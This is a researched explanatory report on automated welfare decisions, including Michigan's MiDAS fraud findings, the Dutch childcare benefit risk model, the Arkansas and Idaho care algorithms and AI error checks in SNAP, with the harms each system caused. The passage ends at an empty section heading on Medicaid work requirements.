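A mismatch triggered an online multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants did not learn what facts had raised suspicion, according to Midpage (2019), a case-law site that summarised an appeal court's opinion. The software then put the case through a fixed decision tree. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later ruling in the same case, confirms that failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud. Thousands of these findings took effect without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

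The agency then stopped the person's benefits, demanded repayment and added a penalty of four times the amount. If wages of US$600 a week disqualified the claimant in the example from any benefit, the claimant would owe US$2,100 in repayments and US$8,400 in penalties. The agency could collect by taking money from wages and intercepting tax refunds. Hyon Pak, one of the people who sued, lost federal tax refunds for three years because of false fraud findings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds reported in *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

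### What was wrong 93 percent of the time?

The best-known statistic about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a 2016 state review. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965 were not fraud. The reviewed cases were not a random sample of those flagged, because the agency had started with cases that the computer had decided alone.

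A fuller review gave a somewhat lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, which implies a precision of at most 15 percent. It also reversed 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had passed to an investigator. The lower rate doesn't prove that investigators caught the computer's mistakes, since the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with.

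A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money, because fraud requires intent and people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier breakdown of 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 percent of those reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. Many of these claimants may have been entitled to everything they received, and the agency had no evidence either way.

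In another 15 percent of those reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. This suggests that calling claimants before deciding would have prevented at least some of the false findings.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. Claimants also sued the state in a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for seizing their property without due process. (A separate federal case was against the software's vendors and individual officials.) In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could receive compensation, and that October the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

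About 3,000 people shared the settlement, Carr (2024) reported in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That is a small fraction of those whose findings were reversed. Michigan Public (2022) reported that some people the state had wrongly accused were not eligible, because the settlement covered only people whose money the agency first took on or after a particular date.

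### What could better software have prevented?

Some of the faults in Robodebt were ordinary programming errors. The online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name was recorded in two different ways. Competent testing would have caught many such errors, but the department launched the system nationally without testing its screens on users or properly evaluating the pilots. The department could also have tested the averaging formula on the files that officers had reviewed by hand, about 20,000 a year, to see how often it produced a debt where the officers had found none.

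Better software could also have made evidence cheaper to gather. It could have held back any debt where the employer had given no exact dates, or requested fortnightly pay figures from the employer before contacting the claimant. Today's language models can read payslips and draft such requests. The government took officers out of the process to save money, so cheaper evidence would have weakened the case for doing without it.

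More capable software still could not have distinguished between the two Australian workers without records of their fortnightly pay. A machine-learning model might have estimated from age and occupation which of them was more likely to have had irregular work, but the law required knowing what each worker earned in a given fortnight, which the model could not have established. Similarly, no analysis of wage totals can show whether a claimant in Michigan meant to deceive the agency.

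The rule in Australia did not come from automation either. In a 2015 version of Robodebt, staff handled the cases manually but still used the tax figures to raise a debt when a person did not respond. Automation let the department apply the rule to far more people. Officials chose to keep using the rule after lawyers had objected, and a more accurate program would not have forced them to show Cabinet the 2014 advice.

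Publishing the rule might have done more good than improving the code, because anyone who knew how the calculation worked could have found the flaw by hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, explain the process in plain language, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. According to Services Australia, the government accepted the Commission's recommendations in full or in principle.

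Agencies still have reason to compare records. Michigan's agency later paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, as Bridge Michigan reported in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. An audit found more than US$245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. A death or prison record, if it belongs to the right person, is direct evidence of whether they were able to work in a given week, while a quarterly wage total doesn't show which weeks someone worked.

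## What happened when risk scores chose which claimants to investigate?

Robodebt and MiDAS turned mismatched wage records into debts. Several European governments have used risk scores at an earlier stage, to choose which claimants officials should investigate. An honest claimant with a wrong score should therefore face only a review. But in the Netherlands a review could ruin a family, because the law punished small mistakes severely.

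### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers up to 96 percent for low earners and a third for high earners. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out afterwards how much each family was entitled to, so a family may have to repay some of it.

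From April 2013 to November 2019 the authority used a "risk classification model" to choose applications for manual review. The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in a letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Staff built the model from applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. Features that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and nursery, raised the score. Each month, before payments went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of scores were below 0.2. Officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had staff for.

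Staff later retrained the model on the cases it had selected and some chosen at random. Random cases help correct the bias in records of past investigations, but only if there are enough of them.

The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a feature. Staff included it because of a benefit fraud involving Bulgarians, and because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score by an amount that depended on the other features. The model scored people with Dutch and another nationality exactly like other Dutch citizens, although press reports often describe dual nationality as a risk factor. A deputy ombudsman questioned the feature in 2013. The authority kept it in the childcare model until October 2018, then removed it because it no longer improved predictions much.

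Single parents, city dwellers, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest risk scores for childcare benefits. This was partly because low earners receive the largest benefits and pay the smallest share of childcare costs, and a small parental contribution often raised the score.

### What a high score led to

Officials checked the selected applications without seeing the score or the reason for the selection. If they found something wrong, they asked the parent for documents. If the documents did not arrive, or the authority failed to record them properly, it could wrongly cut the benefit. Amnesty International reports that selection led to an immediate suspension of payments. But according to the ministry's letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, existing claimants kept their old payment and had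 to wait only for any increase they had requested, while new applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment.

The largest losses came from how the authority applied the law at the time. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim the entire benefit.

Suppose a nursery charges a family €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent, or €10,800. The parents should pay the other €1,200 but pay only €1,000, so the nursery receives €11,800. If the state covered 90 percent of that, the family would be entitled to €10,620 and would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it had to repay the full €10,800, or 60 times as much. Poorer families had received larger benefits, so the same mistake cost them more.

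According to Amnesty International, if the authority had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" against them without checking. Parents with this second label could not repay in instalments. The authority had adopted the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. Van Nispen (2024), in *Speech Michiel van Nispen*, quoted a mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, who had received a letter demanding €125,000.

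Courts could have stopped this much earlier. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

### How much of the harm did the model cause?

The model influenced who faced these demands but did not set their size. A more accurate model might have done more harm, because every small mistake it found could lead to a ruinous debt. Checking the same number of applications at random would probably have found fewer mistakes and ruined fewer families, and it would not have singled out poor or foreign parents.

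The model was not the only source of unequal treatment. In *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) studied everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table shows how often each measure affected people of foreign origin, as a multiple of the rate for people of Dutch origin.

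| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection for receiving a large benefit | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Fraud investigations focused on childcare providers | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Checks before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The highest figure is for investigations that began with suspicions of fraud rather than a score from the model. Officials also searched their databases by nationality. According to Amnesty International, they responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians by investigating all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

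People of foreign origin may have had lower incomes or larger benefits, so these ratios do not prove that the model treated otherwise identical people differently. The Institute took the ratios as grounds to presume discrimination, which left the tax authority to disprove it in each individual case. Whatever its cause, the imbalance mattered because, if both groups made small mistakes equally often, the group that officials checked eight times as often would face about eight times as many demands for repayment.

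Poor record-keeping made the errors of software and staff worse. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, describe a list of people whom the authority suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models referred any new signal about someone on the list to a caseworker, and until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. An earlier suspicion could therefore help produce the evidence for a later one. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Debt collection staff also mistook a checkbox that marked a case for further assessment for proof of fraud, and believed that the person had no right to a personal payment plan.

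Managers had a financial reason not to check accusations too closely. According to Amnesty International, the authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection methods, so it gained from seizing money whether or not an accusation was correct.

Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, argues that people often blame AI for much older problems in welfare administration, including suspicion of claimants, unexplained decisions and harsh penalties. That is largely true of this scandal. The use of nationality was a fault of the model, for which the officials who designed it were responsible. But the repayment rule and the refusal of instalments would have caused great hardship even if officials had picked every file by hand.

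### Findings, fines and compensation

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law, as a later letter to the Tweede Kamer acknowledged. The cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry covered fraud policy more widely. The first conclusion of its report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), is that wrong choices in designing, applying and amending the law created the conditions for much of the misery. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the inquiry also warned that the same thing could happen again.

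The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines were paid by one part of the state to another, so they mattered mainly as findings of illegality.

About 70,000 parents applied for compensation, and the government recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. That figure may be much too high. Seven people closely involved in assessing the parents told the newspaper *NRC* that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 people, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Each of those people received €30,000 or more, which would come to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians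 ignored internal warnings about this, and genuine victims waited longer for help as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

The compensation budget is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments by the start of 2026, the government reported in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but they still had to settle claims for additional damage. The government wants to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027. It will probably miss that date, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

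The cost may rise further. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Three members of parliament asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

### The judgment against SyRI

A court ruled against another Dutch system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), before anyone outside government had seen how it worked. SyRI let public bodies combine their records on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts, housing and other matters. Software then picked out people who might be committing fraud, and an agency could investigate them. Municipalities used it in selected neighbourhoods, mainly poor ones.

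Civil society groups sued, and the Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight benefit fraud. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system reached its results, and the people the system flagged could not defend themselves.

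The court objected to SyRI's secrecy and lack of safeguards. It warned that the system might discriminate against poor people or migrants, but it did not find that this had happened. It did not rule out a more transparent system, and the government did not appeal.

### Inside Rotterdam's model

Journalists later obtained the kind of detail the court had lacked. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent freedom-of-information requests to authorities across Europe about their fraud models. Rotterdam released the model it had used to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and the journalists also obtained the data behind it. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published their reconstruction in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

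The consulting firm Accenture had built the first version. The model combined 500 decision trees, trained on 12,707 past investigations, and used 315 pieces of information about each person. These included age, sex, children, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and past relationships, along with caseworkers' impressions of the person's appearance and motivation. For some written comments, the model used only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

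Because the journalists had the model, they could change one detail at a time and see how the score changed. They found that being female, young, a parent or not fluent in Dutch tended to raise it. These effects could add up, so a young single mother with poor Dutch could get a high score without having done anything suspicious. The score depended heavily on circumstances that are not evidence of fraud and that most people could not easily change. This does not establish that people in those circumstances were honest, or that caseworkers had treated them better.

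Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's audit office criticised it. The city told the journalists it had realised that the model could never be completely free of bias or the appearance of it, and that their findings demonstrated the risk. Rotterdam was unusually open, and agencies that refused such requests escaped the same scrutiny. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, but abandoned it after a trial.

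### Britain's housing benefit and Universal Credit models

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, used a model to select housing benefit claims for review by local councils. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, obtained figures on the results, which the *Guardian* reported in June 2024. About two-thirds of the claims the model marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, so more than 200,000 people faced a needless review.

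In the pilot, 64 percent of the claims marked high risk involved a wrong payment. In regular use, 34 to 37 percent did. A department that planned its staffing around the pilot would have expected nearly twice as many corrections as it got from the same number of reviews.

The DWP said the reviews saved £2.71 for every £1 spent. A precision of about one-third may be enough to justify a short review, but not to stop a payment.

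The department also uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. In December 2024 the *Guardian* published an internal fairness analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion, among other characteristics. The department withheld which age groups and nationalities the model selected too often, because it said fraudsters could use the information. Officials said that a person always made the final decision and that the disparity raised no immediate concern about discrimination.

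In November 2026 the DWP disclosed a limited live test of machine learning for a different task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to review. The department says the model will only help select cases and staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

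The promise that staff will decide is important, but it covers only what happens after files are selected. Dutch officials also made the decisions, without seeing the scores. Even staff who judge every selected file perfectly cannot correct an unfair selection, because they never see the files the model did not select.

### Sweden and France

In 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency began using a machine-learning model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefit for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analysed data on about 6,000 people the agency investigated in 2017. They reported in November 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people of foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. An official inspectorate had concluded in 2018 that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The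 agency stopped using it in 2025, while the Swedish privacy regulator was investigating.

France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, has scored claimants since 2010 to find likely overpayments. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions of the scoring model and published its analysis in 2023. Having a low income, being unemployed or working while receiving a disability allowance could raise a household's score. The fund says it uses the model to find payment errors, most of which are not fraud. The system was still in use in October 2024, when 15 organisations challenged it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

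### When the investigation is the harm

In the SyRI case, the Hague District Court held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no direct legal consequences. Agencies could keep the report on file for up to two years, and the person might never learn that it existed. The court therefore rejected a version of an argument governments often make in defense of risk scores, that a score takes nothing away from anyone.

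An investigation can also be a burden in itself. Claimants may have to hand over months of bank statements, explain gifts from relatives or let an official look around their home. They may lose working hours and spend weeks afraid of losing their income. Some may stop claiming money they are entitled to. If each of the 200,000 needless housing benefit reviews took three hours of a claimant's time, claimants would lose 600,000 hours in total. An agency that counts only its own costs and savings will set the threshold for investigating people too low.

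Scores also tend to send investigators back to the same people. If an agency checks a random 5 percent of claimants each year, a particular person has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being checked three years in a row. A score based on lasting circumstances, such as being a single parent in a poor neighbourhood, can select the same honest person every year. Unless the agency feeds the result of each review back into the score, or limits repeat investigations of people it has cleared, that person has no way to avoid being selected again.

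## What happened when software decided who gets food aid, health cover or home care?

Fraud detection looks for people who receive too much, while eligibility software works out who should receive help and how much. Its typical error is to refuse or cut help to someone entitled to it. Agencies can easily overlook these errors because a person wrongly turned away is recorded as a closed case like any other, whereas an overpayment stays on the books, where an auditor can find it. People entitled to help are also often refused because information is missing. A program that requires a complete file will reject an incomplete one, whether the applicant ignored a letter or the agency lost the reply.

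Delay can also do more lasting harm, because an agency can refund a false debt but can't go back and provide six months of missed help with getting out of bed.

### How Arkansas took home care decisions away from nurses

American states run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, under federal rules. In Arkansas it pays aides to help elderly and disabled people dress, bathe and eat at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of help to allow, up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services said the federal government had approved a merger of two care programmes on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours.

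Nurses still visited, but now they asked each person 286 questions and entered the answers into a computer, according to a *Guardian* article republished by the AI Incident Database. About 60 items counted towards the result. A branching series of rules sorted each person into a level of need, and each level came with a standard number of hours of care. interRAI, an international network of health researchers, had designed the method, which set how much care one level should get relative to another. The state chose the actual hours, so it could have given everyone too little care even if the algorithm had sorted them perfectly.

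Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Her 43 percent cut matched the average alleged by people who sued the state, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Scoring a three instead of a four on one of a handful of questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, found a case in which an assessor had recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

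The company that installed the software also made mistakes. It used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy wrongly. These mistakes reduced the care hours of hundreds of people, The Markup (2020) reported. They were discovered only because of a lawsuit. During a federal hearing, De Liban asked interRAI's president, Brant Fries, to work out one claimant's category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. Fries later estimated that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19 percent of beneficiaries. He did not consider it an error, however, and called the choice between the two versions a "very, very marginal call".

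Ordinary appeals had uncovered none of this. By one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. De Liban told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

Correcting the code would have restored only some of the lost hours, because the state had also set the hours for each level and removed the nurses' discretion. Officials defended the change, saying that the old system invited favouritism and that many people had gained hours. The claimants replied that the state had produced no evidence of favouritism and no figures on who had gained or lost.

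### The Ledgerwood litigation

Seven beneficiaries, including Bradley Ledgerwood, sued in a state court in January 2017. They argued that the department had not properly told the public what it was about to adopt, so the court did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate. In February a judge temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven and cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. It agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that the seven did not have to go through the department's own appeals first.

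On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department's public notice did not describe the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The programme served about 8,800 people at the time, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). The department responded with an emergency rule. Within days Griffen ordered it to stop again, and he later held it in contempt. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order in 2019. In a dissent that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department appeared to have got around the original ruling "by running to the legislature".

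Arkansas could not simply go back to relying on its nurses. A federal official told the state that Washington would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In 2019 the state adopted a simpler algorithm. It classed 30 percent of the people on the programme as entirely ineligible, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by TechTonic Justice, the organisation De Liban went on to found. The Ledgerwood ruling could not prevent this, because it concerned how the state had adopted the old method rather than how much care people needed.

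Nebraska now uses an interRAI assessment too. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 900 people with developmental disabilities have had their funding cut, and that Ohio and Indiana are introducing the tool. A contractor is reviewing Nebraska's version. Disability advocates want the state to restore people's funding until the review is over, Reyes reported in *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (2026). That would be safer, since the state could still lower someone's budget later if the review supported it.

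### Idaho's budget formula and the right to an explanation

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. Around 2011 it introduced a new formula for calculating the budgets, and some fell by as much as 42 percent. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012, and the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, came to cover about 4,000 people.

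The state had developed the formula from records of past participants, but had to throw out about two-thirds of those records because of gaps and obvious mistakes. This is harmless only if the people whose records were discarded resemble the rest. If people with complicated needs have longer files, and longer files contain more mistakes, a formula built on the remaining files will set budgets too low for the people who need the most help.

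The legal argument began with the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states from taking away property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied this protection to welfare benefits, requiring states to give reasons and a hearing before cutting them off. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting Idaho's participants because the state's notices had not properly explained why their budgets were falling. The following year Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled on both the notices and the formula.

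Winmill held that the formula itself violated due process. The state had built it on unreliable data and had not adequately tested its accuracy, so the state was taking away people's care arbitrarily. A fuller notice would not have fixed this, because the number would still have been arbitrary.

The appeals process was unconstitutional for another reason. Participants received no explanation when the state refused them more money, had "no written standards to refer to for guidance", and often had nobody to help them. Someone who doesn't know which answer lowered a budget can't show that the answer was wrong. The officials who heard appeals considered it beyond their authority and expertise to question the formula, according to the ACLU's lawyer, Richard Eppink. Even an accurate formula would need a workable appeal, because an assessor can still enter a wrong answer.

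Idaho agreed in a settlement to build a better and more transparent tool. Fries, whose method Arkansas had used, thought it strange to demand that ordinary people be able to understand such a system, since a washing machine isn't simple either. But the owner of a washing machine can see when it leaves clothes dirty and call a repairer. Idaho's participants could see that they had too little money for care, but nobody who could fix the budget could tell them why.

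### Lost papers, wrong households and mistaken identity

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract worth more than US$1 billion with a group of companies led by IBM to modernise the application process for food aid, Medicaid and cash benefits. Call centres and scanned documents replaced local caseworkers who had known each family's file. If a document went missing, the state could refuse the applicant for "failure to cooperate". The political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* that Indiana refused more than a million applications from 2006 to 2008, 54 percent more than from 2001 to 2003. Some of those refusals were surely correct, and a recession had begun by the end of the period. The state cancelled the contract in 2009, and courts eventually ordered IBM to pay it about US$78 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM. In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court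 ruled that the refusal notices violated due process because they did not explain what was missing.

Tennessee uses a system called TennCare Connect to check whether people qualify for Medicaid. The consulting firm Deloitte built it at a cost of more than US$400 million, and the state began using it in 2019. The program sometimes failed to load the right data or assigned people to the wrong household. The household matters because Medicaid compares its income with a limit that depends on its size. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended people's coverage, and wrote that getting Medicaid should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering".

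The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to link government records that appear to belong to the same person. Officials used it to find households that held cards for subsidised food but seemed too well off to qualify, for example because they owned a car. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that Bismillah Bee's family had lost its card because the system had confused her husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, and India's Supreme Court later ordered it to recheck them. In the first 205,734 recheck requests it processed, the state found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5 percent. If that share held for all the cancelled cards, about 140,000 eligible households lost subsidised food. The true share could be higher or lower, because many families never asked for a recheck.

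### What does the food aid error rate measure?

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The federal government has always paid for the food itself. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, most states will have to pay part of that cost from October 2027 if their *payment error rate* is 6 percent or more.

To calculate the rate, auditors take a random sample of households on SNAP and work out what each should have received. They add up the differences between the right and actual amounts and divide by the total paid:

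payment error rate = sum of |amount paid − amount due| / total amount paid

They ignore differences of up to US$58 a month if the household was eligible. Overpayments and underpayments both count, since the rate is meant to measure how accurately states apply the rules. If one family gets US$100 too much and another US$100 too little, the errors total US$200 instead of cancelling out.

The national payment error rate for SNAP, the US food aid program, was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025, or US$10.1 billion, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* splits this into 9.28 percent overpaid and 1.33 percent underpaid. The figure is not a fraud rate, because most of these errors are honest mistakes, often by officials.

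Under the standard rules, a state with a rate between 6 and 8 percent will pay 5 percent of benefits, one between 8 and 10 percent will pay 10 percent, and one at 10 percent or above will pay 15 percent. Congress gave the states with the highest rates a delay, so Alaska, at 23.15 percent, will owe nothing in the first year, while New Jersey, which cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent, may owe about US$100 million.

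### States turn to AI to find SNAP errors

States have responded by buying software to check cases. Much of the recent coverage draws on Rebecca Plevin's Proof News investigation, "As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help", as Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) explains. Blake summarised Plevin's findings for *Newsweek* in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The table combines these findings with the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' estimates of what each state may owe.

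| | Michigan | Nevada | West Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, fiscal 2025 | 9.89 percent | 6.22 percent | 6.69 percent |
| Possible state share | 10 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Approximate cost in fiscal 2028 | US$300 million | US$50 million | US$30 million |
| Software | MiCARA | SAS Payment Integrity | SAS Payment Integrity |
| Reported results | US$150,000 in potential errors from 17,500 reviews | US$130,000 a month in overpayments | Not fully in use until early 2027 |

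Michigan's tool looks for inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Nevada's tool scores cases by risk so that staff can start with the most doubtful ones. Officials in all three states say staff still make the decisions. Florida has approved US$4 million for a similar purpose, and New York City uses AI to spot mismatched calculations before staff process a case, as Stratman reported in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*.

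The early results are modest. Nevada's possible US$50 million bill implies that its households receive about US$1 billion a year in benefits, or US$83 million a month. Correcting US$130,000 of monthly overpayments would lower the error rate by about 0.16 percentage points, to just above the 6 percent limit. A slightly larger reduction could save the state US$50 million, so its US$1 million investment is understandable. Michigan's tool found less than US$9 in potential errors for each case reviewed.

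None of these figures shows how often the software is wrong. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, a striking omission given the state's history with the MiDAS fraud findings. Nevada says its system has not caused wrongful refusals or delays. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the group has asked for evidence that the state's tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language.

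Agencies also have incomplete data for building such tools. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), a modelling study, notes that the public audit data omit households found to be wholly ineligible. A model trained on audits of people who receive SNAP also cannot learn to recognise those whom the state wrongly refused.

### Does the error rate reward states for turning people away?

Critics are only partly right that states can improve their payment error rates by refusing eligible people, since a wrongful refusal does not count as a payment error. Corinth (2026) showed in *Paying for Payment Errors* that adding a household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. States therefore gain from keeping households whose circumstances are easy to verify, while people with irregular pay or complicated living arrangements are at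 risk of being wrongly refused.

Suppose a state pays 100 households US$300 each a month, with US$3,000 in errors. Its error rate is 10 percent, so it must pay 15 percent of benefits, or US$4,500. Ten of the households have irregular incomes, and the state gets their payments wrong by US$100 each on average, though all ten may be entitled to most of what they receive. If the state drives those ten away, it has US$2,000 in errors on US$27,000 of benefits, an error rate of 7.4 percent. The share of benefits it must pay then falls to 5 percent, or US$1,350.

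An accurate risk score would help the state find those ten households. Staff could then call the households' employers and correct the payments, or demand more and more documents until the families gave up. Either approach would lower the error rate, so no one can tell from a falling rate whether a state is using its software well.

The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately, and the result doesn't affect how much of the benefits a state must pay for. States made an error in 44.5 percent of the refusals, terminations and suspensions examined for fiscal 2023, according to *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* from FNS, the federal agency that oversees SNAP. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, treats a similar measure for 2024 as the share of eligible people who were wrongly denied help. That overstates the problem, because the measure includes late and unclear notices. The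 decision itself was wrong in 17 percent of the 2023 cases.

PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) reported that SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13 percent in 12 months. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities partly blames pressure to reduce errors. Corinth compared states with stronger and weaker incentives to cut their error rates and found no link with how far enrolment fell. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a new law could have made every state more cautious. The law also widened work requirements and removed some immigrants' eligibility. There is no good evidence that AI checks caused much of the fall, and some of the AI systems were not yet fully running.

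### Automating the Medicaid work requirements

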